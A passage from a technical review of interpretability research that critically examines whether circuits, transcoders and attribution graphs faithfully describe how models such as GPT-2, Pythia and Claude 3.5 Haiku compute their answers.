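Replacement models can have a similar problem. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a toy network that computes its output in several successive steps. The replacement model matched the network's behaviour by adding up one-step computations instead.

### Nearly separate circuits for the IOI task

*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) suggests that many circuits may be faithful, but a circuit that is also complete should be relatively unique. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, argue against this with circuits from GPT-2 small. They learned a mask that selects a circuit for the indirect object identification (IOI) task, then learned a second mask with an added penalty for reusing the first circuit's edges. The two circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96, or 4.1% of all the edges in either. With everything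 else in the model set to zero, each circuit ranks the right name above the wrong one on every prompt. Removing either circuit from the model lowers accuracy to about 46%.

Their explanation is that different sets of connections can easily add up to nearly the same result. Suppose 20 connections each add between −1 and 1 to a score. They have about a million subsets (2²⁰), whose totals lie between −20 and 20. If we divide that range into 4,000 intervals of width 0.01, at least one must contain 263 or more subsets. Those subsets all give the same answer unless their totals are very close to a tie. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, some of these subsets barely overlap.

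Their own results cast doubt on their conclusion that both circuits are already active when the model runs normally. Removing the first circuit leaves 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289 edges in place, but the model can no longer do the task. Either the 96 shared edges are essential, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is switched off. In both cases, the model does not contain two complete, independent mechanisms.

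The smallest circuit found has three edges, which run from the input to the first MLP, from there to the value of head L10H7, and from that head to the output. Run alone, it ranks the right name above the wrong one on 86.7% of prompts. But in the intact model, L10H7 is a negative name mover, which means it lowers the right name's score.

The circuit omits everything that feeds the head's queries and keys, so the head must attend equally to every token. The head probably still lowers the score of each name it attends to. If so, it lowers the score of "John", which appears twice, more than that of "Mary", which appears once, and the circuit gets the right answer using a head that works against the right answer in the intact model.

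A stricter objective reduces the number of competing circuits. Chen and colleagues also ran Edge Pruning repeatedly, learning masks from different random starting points. When the circuits had to match only the right answer on the IOI task, the least similar pair overlapped by 6.4%. When they had to match the model's probabilities for all tokens, the lowest overlap rose to 34.0%.

### Different circuits, same computation

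Two circuits with different connections can also carry out the same computation. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word from an earlier sequence, and the words ranged from rare to common. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

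To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. They found six models that used different components for the two rules, and their tests detected the difference. They treated each head and MLP as a single unit, so they could have missed differences inside them.

Listing the connections two circuits share is therefore a poor way to decide whether they describe the same mechanism. This point helps defend circuits that differ only because a search method chose between interchangeable connections, but not the circuits in Drori's experiment, which gave opposite answers to the same prompts.

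### Does an explanation have to be unique?

Méloux and colleagues consider the more practical reply that explanations only need to help people predict or control a model. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* describes a similar view, that researchers should judge interpretability by its success on tasks that stand in for their real goals.

In Yavuz's experiments, someone who only wanted to change the model's answer, for example from "Scar" to "Simba", could often have used either of two separate groups of neurons, so it would be a mistake to call either group *the* mechanism. Such alternatives occurred in 13 of 15 cases where the model was less confident and 4 of 13 where it was more confident, though Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.

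The reply works for prediction only where the competing explanations agree. All 85 XOR circuits give the same outputs, so any of them can be used to predict what the intact network will answer. But if one circuit contains a neuron that another leaves out, the two can give different predictions about the effect of deleting that neuron.

Méloux and colleagues compare competing explanations to the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but predict the same experimental results. The comparison suits explanations that no experiment can separate, but a single prompt naming two people of the same gender can tell Drori's two rules apart.

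## Does an isolated circuit predict new inputs and combined tasks?

New prompts can also confirm an explanation if researchers use the circuit to predict the model's behaviour on them and the predictions are correct. Gao and colleagues tested a second circuit from their weight-sparse models this way, using it to predict mistakes the model would make on unfamiliar code.

### An average that stands in for a count

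The task is to finish a list in Python code with "]" if the list is flat, or "]]" if it is a list inside another list. Gao and colleagues are reasonably confident that the model does this in three steps:

- A channel responds to every opening bracket.
- An attention head in layer 2 attends equally to all the tokens so far, so it writes the average of that channel into the residual stream. This average stands for how deeply the list is nested.
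- A head in layer 4 compares the average with a threshold, and raises the score of "]]" only if the average is high enough.

An average works as a count only while the length of the text stays about the same. Suppose the channel is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15. In ten tokens of code, a flat list with one opening bracket gives 0.1 and a nested list with two gives 0.2, so the circuit closes both correctly. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1 and the circuit wrongly closes it with a single bracket. If a five-token comment with two unmatched opening brackets comes before the flat list, the average rises to 3/15, or 0.2, and the circuit wrongly chooses "]]".

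The model made both mistakes. A code comment with unmatched brackets led it to close a flat list with "]]". On long nested lists, the unpruned model wrongly output "]", and this error correlated with the strength of the channel that carries the average. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, so the weakness is not specific to sparse training. The dense models may fail for reasons other than averaging, though.

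The failure on long lists is the stronger evidence for averaging, because stray brackets in a comment would also mislead a model that only counted opening brackets, while a long nested list would not. The result also shows that an incomplete account can still predict well. Gao and colleagues merged some redundant nodes by hand, and their description omits 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons. The prediction still held because it depended on the averaging step, which the intact model also carries out.

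### Simplified models that do worse than the original

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) also studied brackets, but their simplified models often failed on new inputs. The researchers trained small two-layer transformers on sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent unmatched opening one. The first layer seems to compute the nesting depth at each position, and the head in the second layer uses that depth to find the matching bracket.

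They simplified this second head by keeping only the few directions in which its queries and keys varied most across 1,000 training sequences. With four directions, the simplified version reproduced nearly all of the original's predictions on new sequences whose pattern of opening and closing had occurred in training. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost perfectly accurate. A version with eight directions also did badly at depths of 11 and 12, which the original often handled correctly.

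Friedman and colleagues think the simplified head keeps coarse information, such as whether a depth is odd or even, but loses finer differences. Parity is enough to tell a bracket at depth 3 from one at depth 4, but not from one at depth 5. The loss won't show up on sequences where the head never has to tell depth 3 from depth 5.

A similar gap appeared in models trained to predict the next character of Java code. Models with simplified heads agreed with the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, though more deeply nested Java did not reduce agreement. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head, which behaves like an induction head, reduced agreement on such words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages.

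Another simplification had the opposite effect, slightly improving accuracy on deeper nesting. Friedman and colleagues made the second head of the bracket model give all its attention to its top-ranked bracket, and the simplified model otherwise matched the original. The original sometimes gives the right bracket the most attention but gives the others enough to get the answer wrong.

### An IOI circuit that does better than its model

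The rule usually attributed to the IOI circuit is to discard any name that appears twice. It gives no answer if both names do. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, therefore tested GPT-2 small on prompts that repeat both names, by adding "Mary was happy" before John gives the drink. A further variant also adds "Mary sat on a bench". These are the average logit differences for 200 prompts of each kind:

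| Prompt | Intact model | Circuit alone | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, "Mary" once | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| "Mary" twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| "Mary" three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model still prefers "Mary" once both names repeat, but less strongly with each repetition. Neither the rule nor the circuit predicts this. The rule predicts no preference for "Mary" once both names repeat, and a preference for "John" when "Mary" is repeated more. The circuit predicts that the preference for "Mary" will stay about as strong as before.

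Nainani and colleagues traced the circuit's success to the knockouts used to run it alone, which in effect determine which name it rejects. The duplicate-token heads stay active only at the second "John", because that was the only repeated name in the original prompts. At every other position, researchers replace these heads' output with an average, so the S-Inhibition heads don't receive the information that "Mary" is also repeated. In the intact model, S-Inhibition head L8H6 attends about equally to the repeated "John" and the repeated "Mary", but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John".

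When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits on the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads, with 10 extra connections for the second "Mary" and another 10 for the third. These circuits reached 76.5% and 77.8% of the model's logit difference. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is fair as a claim about which heads the model uses. But using the original circuit to predict the model's margin gives a value 2.6 times too large on the hardest prompts.

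The bracket and IOI errors go in opposite directions because the missing parts have opposite effects on the new inputs. The simplified bracket head had lost distinctions that the original needs to get unfamiliar patterns right, so it performed worse than the original. The IOI circuit had lost connections that cause errors when both names repeat, so it performed better than the full model. Concentrating all the attention on one bracket also removed something that was hurting performance. None of these losses had made much difference on the familiar inputs, so a high faithfulness score there doesn't even show whether the circuit will perform better or worse than the model on other inputs.

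### How the circuit depends on the prompts used to find it

Many search methods, including EAP-IG, average each connection's estimated effect over a set of prompts and keep the highest-scoring connections. If different prompts rely on different mechanisms, averaging can merge them. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) deliberately caused this in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for circuits for addition and for entity binding, which is remembering which things go together. For example, after reading that a key is in box D and a rose is in box C, the model has to complete "Box D contains the" with "key". Each circuit contains 5% of the model's connections and is scored by the faithfulness ratio f.

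| Prompts used to find the circuit | f on addition | f on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does at least as well on each task as the circuit found for that task alone. Of its connections, 15% occur only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the binding circuit, 28% in both and 2% in neither. The mixed circuit looks like two mechanisms listed together, but its scores don't show this.

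The same thing could happen within a single task. Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the syntax, complexity or kind of words, and made 136 comparisons between pairs of variants in three models. They counted a transfer as a failure only if the loss of faithfulness exceeded their noise estimate. In 43 comparisons, each variant's circuit worked on the other variant. In 86, only one circuit did, and in seven, neither did. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts asking about the first item in a list scored 0.93 on those prompts and 0.27 on prompts asking about the eighth.

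Failure to transfer in both directions is the best evidence that two variants use different mechanisms. One-way failures are harder to interpret because one mechanism may include the other, or the 5% limit may have cut connections that hardly matter for one variant but are essential for the other. Counting shared connections doesn't help, since the median overlap was 0.55 for one-way pairs and 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways.

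Some changes to the prompts are harmless, such as switching between common and rare words in the copying experiment by Makou and colleagues. They found the same in a smaller test on subject-verb agreement. Researchers therefore have to establish a circuit's range for each kind of change.

Rai and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by which connections matter for them, then finding a circuit for each group. In mixtures of two tasks, every group contained prompts from only one task. The groups also largely separated the two task variants in all seven pairs where neither variant's circuit transferred to the other. For the other pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones. To predict the model's behaviour on a new prompt, one would also need to know which group the prompt belongs to, and Rai and colleagues leave that problem open.

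### What a certified circuit guarantees

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, aim to make search results less sensitive to individual examples. They draw 1,000 random subsamples of the data, dropping each example with probability p, and run the search on each one. A component enters the certified circuit only if the search selects it in more than a share τ of the subsamples. If the results are too mixed to include or exclude a component confidently, the method leaves it out.

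Suppose someone now replaces r of the original examples. A subsample that happens to drop all r is unaffected, and this has probability pʳ. The component's selection rate can therefore change by at most 1 − pʳ. To keep that rate above one half, it is enough that

τ − (1 − pʳ) ≥ 0.5

The usual settings for images are p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95. One replacement can lower the selection rate by at most 0.4, from 0.95 to 0.55, so the component keeps its majority. Two replacements could lower the rate by 0.64, to 0.31, so the guarantee covers only one replacement, insertion or deletion. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence because the selection rates are estimates. Other settings allow up to 59 changes but need more data.

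The guarantee applies to the search method rather than the model, so a method that ignored the data and always returned the same useless circuit would satisfy it. Anani and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on data unlike the data used in the search. They used the standard ImageNet photographs to find one circuit per class in the image classifier ResNet-101.

| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
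|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C (corrupted images) | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV (unusual poses and settings) | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A (images chosen to fool classifiers) | 7% | 60% | 94% |

On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits classify 94% of images correctly and the model 7%, so they must disagree on at least 87% of images. The circuits therefore predict the model's answers poorly on this dataset, although Anani and colleagues conclude that they capture the concept better and generalise to new data.

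High accuracy is also easier to reach here than it looks, because each circuit is tested only on images of its own class. A "crocodile" circuit that always output "crocodile" would score 100%. The circuit sizes were also the ones that gave the best score on each set of test images. In GPT-2 small, where the model did well on the shifted prompts, the circuits' scores stayed much closer to the model's. On a harder version of the IOI task, the model scored 79%, the ordinary circuit 85% and the certified one 91%.

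### Joining circuits

*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) conjectures that if a circuit is the smallest block of computation for a task, merging the circuits for two subtasks should approximate the circuit for a task that needs both.

In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2025) looked for circuits that might combine in this way. They trained a transformer with 58 million parameters on ten string-editing operations, such as copying a string, reversing it, repeating it (ABC becomes ABCABC), and "echo", which repeats the last symbol (ABC becomes ABCC). For each operation, they then learned a mask that kept some individual neurons and mean-ablated the rest.

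Some circuits transferred in only one direction. The repeat circuit copied strings with 90% accuracy, but the copy circuit never repeated them correctly. This makes sense because repeating a string includes copying it. Overlap was again a poor predictor of transfer. The circuits for reversing a string, swapping its first and last symbols, and moving its first symbol to the end had overlaps of 0.36 to 0.42, compared with about 0.09 expected for random sets of the same size. Yet none of the three was more than 27% accurate on another's operation.

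Mondorf and colleagues then joined pairs of circuits by keeping every neuron that was in either. One pair gave these accuracies:

| Circuit | Copy | Echo | Repeat | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | 90% | 6% | 86% | 12% |
| Reverse | 0% | 0% | 0% | 96% |
| Both joined | 80% | 78% | 69% | 10% |

The joined circuit can echo, which neither of its parts could do, and Mondorf and colleagues take this as a sign of some modularity. But echoing is not a combination of repeating and reversing, since doing both in turn would change ABC into CBACBA. The intact model echoes perfectly, and each neuron added to a circuit makes it more like the intact model, so the extra neurons may have restored enough of the model for it to echo. Adding the same number of random neurons instead would test this explanation.

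The last column is stronger evidence against self-contained blocks. The joined circuit contains every neuron of the reversing circuit, yet its accuracy at reversing is 10%, compared with 96% for the reversing circuit alone. In the joined circuit, the neurons from the repeating circuit are also active, and the neurons outside both circuits are held at their averages from the repeating task. Joining the swapping and reversing circuits reduced accuracy less, from 94% to 60% at swapping and from 96% to 45% at reversing. Accuracy at moving the first symbol to the end rose to 33%, from 7% and 0% for the separate circuits.

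*CircuitTree* (2026) notes that earlier work combined at most a few circuits and mostly checked whether they could still do their original tasks. It prunes a classifier based on the speech model HuBERT into many circuits, each for a single speech sound, and combines them into a syllable classifier. This uses the circuits as parts of a new system, which could work even if the original network doesn't recognise syllables by combining them.

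### Whether one circuit serves every case of a task

Addition is a natural test because the same procedure works for numbers of any length. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, split addition into 64 subtasks by the number of digits, from one to eight, in each of the two numbers. For each subtask, Sun scored every connection in Gemma-2-2b by how much ablating it changed performance, then compared the rankings between subtasks.

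The subtasks fell into about five groups when two counted as equivalent if their rankings had a correlation of at least 0.6. Problems with a much longer first number were in a different group from those with a much longer second number. Accuracy also differed, although the order of the numbers doesn't affect their sum. The model solved 63% of problems when a six-digit number came before a three-digit one, but 41% when the three-digit number came first. It solved 67% of problems with two six-digit numbers, which belong to the equal-length group. Making the second number one digit longer moved the problem into another group, and accuracy dropped to 22%.

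The number of groups depends on the cut-off. At a correlation of 0.4 there is only one group, so all 64 subtasks have a lot in common. A separate analysis without a cut-off gave similar groups, which makes them more credible. But Sun compared the groups with accuracies measured on the same subtasks, so the result shows that circuits and accuracy change together, not that one change causes the other.

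Sun also reports that asking two larger models to reason step by step made their rankings more stable on questions about sports. The "subtasks" in that test were random fifths of one dataset, so, as Sun acknowledges, the test mostly measures how much the rankings vary between samples.

Even for genuine subtasks, a change of circuit does not always mean worse performance. Sun compared how Phi-1.5, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, handles logical expressions with and without parentheses. In expressions that use only "not", parentheses never change the answer, yet the model relied on different connections when they were present, and its performance fell by 40%. In expressions that also use "and", parentheses can change the answer. For example, "not (True and False)" is true, but "not True and False" is false. The model again relied on different connections, but its accuracy stayed about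 the same. To predict accuracy from a change of circuit, one therefore has to know whether the task calls for a different computation.

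## Do features act in the model as they do in the model built to explain it?

Most of the circuits discussed so far consist of heads, neurons and the connections between them. Such a circuit shows which parts matter, but researchers still have to work out what information each part carries. A circuit made of features is easier to read, because each node should stand for something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 5. But researchers can't read features directly off a trained model. They train a second network to find them, so the circuit they draw is, strictly speaking, a circuit in the second network.

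### Sparse dictionaries and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of features by reconstructing a model's activations. It might show that a feature for Texas is active after one layer and a feature for Austin after a later one. Tracing how the first produces the second is much harder, because MLPs lie between them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that a dictionary feature is typically a combination of very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Changing the Texas feature therefore changes many neurons, by amounts that depend on what else is active.

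One proposal is to use a transcoder, which is built like a sparse autoencoder but learns to predict an MLP's output from its input. Because the transcoder replaces the MLP's whole computation, researchers can calculate a feature's direct effect on a later feature by multiplying weights, without tracing it through thousands of neurons.

Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. If a(k) is the list of feature activations at layer k, and W(k→ℓ) holds the weights with which those features write to the MLP output at layer ℓ, the prediction for that output is

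ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W(k→ℓ) · a(k), summed over all k up to ℓ

The largest one for their 18-layer model has 10 million features, about 88 of them active on an average token, and predicts the MLP outputs with a normalised error of about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024, one with 30 million features has an error of 21.7%.

A low error doesn't show that the model uses these features. Neither does a convincing description of them, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) stress in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. They also cite experiments in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

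### An exact copy for one prompt

When the transcoder takes the place of every MLP, the errors at each layer feed into the next. This is the setting in which Ameisen and colleagues' replacement matched the 18-layer model's most likely next token on only half of the prompts. To get closer, they build a separate "local replacement model" for each prompt:

- Run the original model on the prompt, and record its attention weights, the denominators in its normalisation steps and its MLP outputs.
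- Hold the attention weights and denominators at the recorded values.
- Replace each MLP with the transcoder's features.
- At each layer and token position, add a fixed error term, equal to the recorded MLP output minus the transcoder's prediction.

The error terms make every activation and logit equal the original model's, however bad the transcoder is. If none of the transcoder's features ever fired, the error terms would supply the entire MLP output and the match would still be exact.

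The copy can stop matching the original model when an activation changes, because its error term stays fixed. Suppose an MLP squares its input x, and the transcoder has learned to output 2x. On a prompt where x is 3, the MLP outputs 9 and the transcoder outputs 6, so an error term of 3 makes the copy exact. If an experimenter raises x to 4, the MLP outputs 16, but the copy outputs 8 + 3 = 11. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it.

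Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, measured both kinds of replacement in FLUX.1[schnell], an image generator that turns noise into a picture in four steps. When transcoders replaced 32 MLPs at every step, the internal representation of the final image had an average cosine similarity of 0.78 to the original. In the local version, which adds error terms and fixes attention, the similarity was between 0.985 and 1.000, depending on the step. Some of this gap arises because the local version replaced the MLPs at only one step at a time.

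### Reading an attribution graph

With attention and normalisation fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum, and an attribution graph lists its terms. The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely outputs. The edge from source s to target t has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) · w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the combined weight of every route from s to t that doesn't pass through another feature. If a target receives 1.2 from one feature, −0.3 from another and 0.1 from an error node, its input is 1.0, apart from constant terms.

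A feature can also act through intermediate features. To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges and scale those entering each node so that they sum to 1. If A is the resulting matrix, the total influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A path with two edges weighted 0.5 and 0.4 adds 0.2 to the influence of its first node on its last. Because it uses absolute values, influence measures how strongly one node should affect another, but not in which direction. Ameisen and colleagues use it to prune the graph, which typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the explained behaviour.

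Error nodes have no incoming edges, so every path traced back to one stops there. Two scores measure how much of a graph this affects. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with more weight given to influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that traces back to the prompt. If a path has three steps and 10% of the input at each comes from errors, completeness is 0.9 but the replacement score is 0.9³, or 0.73. On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone", the completeness score was 0.80 and the replacement score was 0.61.

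### Testing the graph's predictions

An attribution graph implies predictions about the original model, for example that suppressing feature A will weaken feature B, which will weaken feature C and lower the score of the answer. Ameisen and colleagues tested such predictions for pairs of features on 20 prompts. They ablated each feature in every graph and measured the relative change in the activations of later features. The average Spearman correlation between these changes and the influence in the graph was 0.72. In a similar test on the model's output, a feature's influence predicted the effect of ablating it better than its direct edge to the output did, and both were better predictors than its activation.

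The 0.72 correlation compares the order of the effects, ignoring their sign, so a graph could score well while getting the sizes wrong. Because a cross-layer feature writes to many layers, ablating it by subtracting its contribution at each one in turn could count the same effect twice. Ameisen and colleagues therefore keep attention fixed, calculate the altered MLP outputs for three layers in advance, hold those fixed too, and let the model respond only after that. They point out that the direct effect of A on B is then nearly guaranteed to match the graph, because it follows from the same weights. Only indirect effects, such as the change in C, test the graph. The correlation covers both direct and indirect effects, so it probably overstates how well the graph predicts the indirect ones.

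*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) has better evidence that knock-on effects are real. The researchers gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the right next word is "an" because the word after it is "accountant". In the graphs, features for "accountant" fed into features that promote "an". Setting the "accountant" features to zero made "an" less likely where the model had been right, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely where the model had been wrong. When all the other features were frozen, the effects were much weaker, and boosting the "accountant" features hurt as often as it helped. So the intermediate features matter, as they do in the graphs. The same interventions had almost no effect when the right word was "a", the more common article, which the models already tended to predict.

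### How the errors grow from layer to layer

A harder test compares how the entire local replacement model and the original model respond to the same change. Ameisen and colleagues changed both models at a single token position by shifting the residual stream in a random direction, shifting it in one that a particular feature responds to, or altering an earlier feature. They then compared the resulting changes in activations at each later layer.

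One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the responses were equally long, a similarity of 0.8 would give an error of 0.4 (2 − 2 × 0.8), so the two figures reflect much the same disagreement, an angle of about 37 degrees. Across other starting layers and kinds of change, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had a similarity of around 0.6–0.8 in the next layer. The discrepancies compounded in later layers, where the direction of the response became gradually less accurate and its size could be badly wrong.

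Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the effects in the local model are too large because its normalization denominators are fixed. If a change doubles the length of the residual stream, the original model halves what later components read from it. The local model keeps dividing by the old value, so its components read values twice as large as in the original model, and what they add to the stream is also too large.

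Transcoders with larger dictionaries predicted the MLP outputs more accurately, but their responses to a change were, if anything, slightly less accurate in direction and clearly less accurate in size. Choosing a transcoder by its reconstruction error could therefore mean choosing one that predicts the effects of interventions less well.

The same paper reports many successful interventions, which seem to conflict with these results, but most of them were much less demanding tests. Ameisen and colleagues usually changed a whole group of related features, checked only whether other groups went up or down, and reported the range of layers that gave the largest effect. They also tended to reverse a feature's activation instead of removing it, giving it a negative value it never has on a real prompt. In one case they had to multiply the activation by −5 before the output changed much.

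In one such test, on the problem 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph correctly predicted which path an intervention would disrupt, but not the model's exact answer. One path in the graph works out the last digit, and another works out the rough size of the sum. Reversing the features for "ends in 6" disrupted the first path and left the second mostly intact. The model answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing the features for "ends in 9" should give 92, since 6 + 6 is 12, but the model answered 91.

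### Why the graph and the model diverge

Some of the divergence comes from attention. The graph takes the attention weights as given, so it shows what information a head moved but not why the head attended there. On the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph has edges from the earlier "Sally" straight to the answer "Sally". The graph leaves out that an induction head would find the name because it follows an earlier "Aunt". A reader of the graph would therefore have no reason to expect a different answer if the first "Aunt" became "Uncle". Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B but not to 1945. The tests described above also held attention fixed, so they could not have detected this kind of failure.

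Error terms also cause mismatches between the two models, because they stay constant when the MLP's input changes, whereas the part of the MLP they stand for would respond. They can also hide the whole computation. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a request, written in scrambled letters, for malicious software, almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node, and the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from.

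The graph also leaves out features that are inactive on the prompt, even if their inactivity explains the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for well-known people suppress "can't answer" features. The "can't answer" features are off for the basketball player Michael Jordan and on for the invented Michael Batkin. If such a feature gets +2 from the general form of the question and −3 from a famous name, its total input is −1, so it stays off and the graph omits it. Removing the name's contribution raises the input to +2 and turns the feature on. The model may then decline to answer, and the graph would not show why. Researchers can add inactive features by hand, but they first need to guess which of the millions matter, for example by comparing the prompts about Jordan and Batkin.

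People also make errors when they predict a feature's behaviour from its label. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", and found no feature that was active on all twelve. Someone who labelled one of the features "say 'during'" would expect it to be active far more often than it is.

The last cause is specific to cross-layer transcoders, which can merge several steps of the model's computation into one. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the 18-layer model answers "Denmark". A graph built from ordinary transcoders, one per layer, contains a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. They also activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce one another. The cross-layer graph replaces all the Copenhagen features with features in layer 1 that write directly to the later layers. The average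 path from prompt to output is 2.3 steps in cross-layer graphs, compared with 3.7 in per-layer ones, which makes them easier to read.

But the two graphs imply different effects from an intervention halfway through the model. If the model keeps passing Copenhagen along from layer to layer, removing it in a middle layer should weaken everything after that. The cross-layer graph has no middle-layer Copenhagen features to remove. Repeating the signal across layers is plausible because the norm of the residual stream grows with depth in many models, so a signal has to be amplified to stay readable after normalisation. The sparsity penalty favours the shorter account, since one active feature usually incurs a smaller penalty than seven. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found the same bias in its toy network, where the true steps were known. It also reports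 preliminary evidence from real language models that the two kinds of transcoder sometimes suggest sharply different explanations of the same behaviour.

### Ablating pairs of features in an image model

Mazur and colleagues repeated the test on pairs of features in FLUX.1[schnell], using a design that was stricter in one respect. They subtracted a feature's contribution from the original model at one position and let everything else, including attention, run normally. They note that ablating a feature in the local replacement model would have been pointless, because the graph describes that model by construction.

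They built graphs for 86 target features, 51 in the part of the network that processes the image and 35 in the part that processes the prompt. In each graph they ablated the 30 most influential features one at a time and compared the effect on each of the other 29 with the graph's prediction. The table gives averages over the graphs.

| | Image targets | Text targets |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the target's input from features in the pruned graph | 46.1% | 84.1% |
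| Share from error nodes | 30.1% | 3.5% |
| Spearman correlation of predicted and actual effects | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Pearson correlation of predicted and actual effects | 0.77 | 0.74 |

The figure for images is close to the 0.72 that Ameisen and colleagues found in language models, which is encouraging given that attention was free to change. But results for single graphs ranged from 0.32 to 0.90, and the targets came from the paper's own case studies rather than a random sample.

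The text graphs account for far more of their targets' input, but they rank the effects of ablations less accurately. Mazur and colleagues trace this to weaker pairs, where two features assigned equal influence by the graph could differ tenfold in their actual effects. A graph that accounts for most of a feature's input on one prompt may therefore still mispredict what happens when part of that input is removed.

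Their graphs did suggest an intervention that nobody would have found from single features. A feature that is active on the word "dog" has negative edges to features for cats. On prompts asking for a dog, multiplying the dog features by −60 removed the dog in 29 of 36 images but produced a cat in only one. Multiplying the feature with the negative edges by −60 produced no cats. Changing both, at the lower strengths of −20 and −30, produced a cat in 36% of the images. People judged the images without knowing which intervention had produced them. The result supports the negative edges, although multipliers this large push the model far outside its normal range.

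### Changing one fact in the model

A replacement model could also fail because the original has changed since the replacement was trained. Friedman and Song (2026) tested this in *Circuit-Diff*, using Gemma-2-2B and a cross-layer transcoder with 426,000 features. They altered one fact at a time with MEMIT, an editing method that makes a small change to the weights of several MLPs. One edit moved the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. They then drew new attribution graphs with the old transcoder.

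In 20 such trials, the replacement score on prompts about the edited fact fell by a median of about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. The drop was the same on rephrased prompts, and prompts about other subjects were hardly affected. The gap between the scores makes sense if the edit adds a small error at each of several steps. In the three-step example above, raising the error at each step from 10% to 20% lowers completeness by 0.1 but the replacement score by 0.22. Training the transcoder further on the edited model did not restore the replacement score, perhaps because the training text was general and rarely touched on the edited fact.

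The old features were still somewhat useful. Friedman and Song took those that had become active after an edit and switched them on in the unedited model. The top 5% raised the new answer's logit, relative to the average logit, by 9.98, compared with 5.90 for an equal number of features chosen by their influence in the graph. Single features rarely had much effect on the answer, because several features share each concept. The fall in the replacement score is still a problem for using a graph to plan an edit, because the graph gets worse specifically on the fact that the edit changes.

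### Does the graph explain the substitute?

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make the general objection that an attribution graph explains the substitute model, and holds for the original model only if the two work alike, which matching outputs cannot establish. Šekrst and Geld compare this to biology, where researchers study a convenient organism and assume that another one resembles it.

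The best evidence that features found with a transcoder also act in the original model comes from an experiment by Anthropic researchers on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers "Austin", and the graph shows a Texas feature becoming active as an intermediate step. When the researchers suppressed that feature in the original model and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". If the substitute model built with the transcoder had misrepresented the computation, this predicted change would probably not have appeared.

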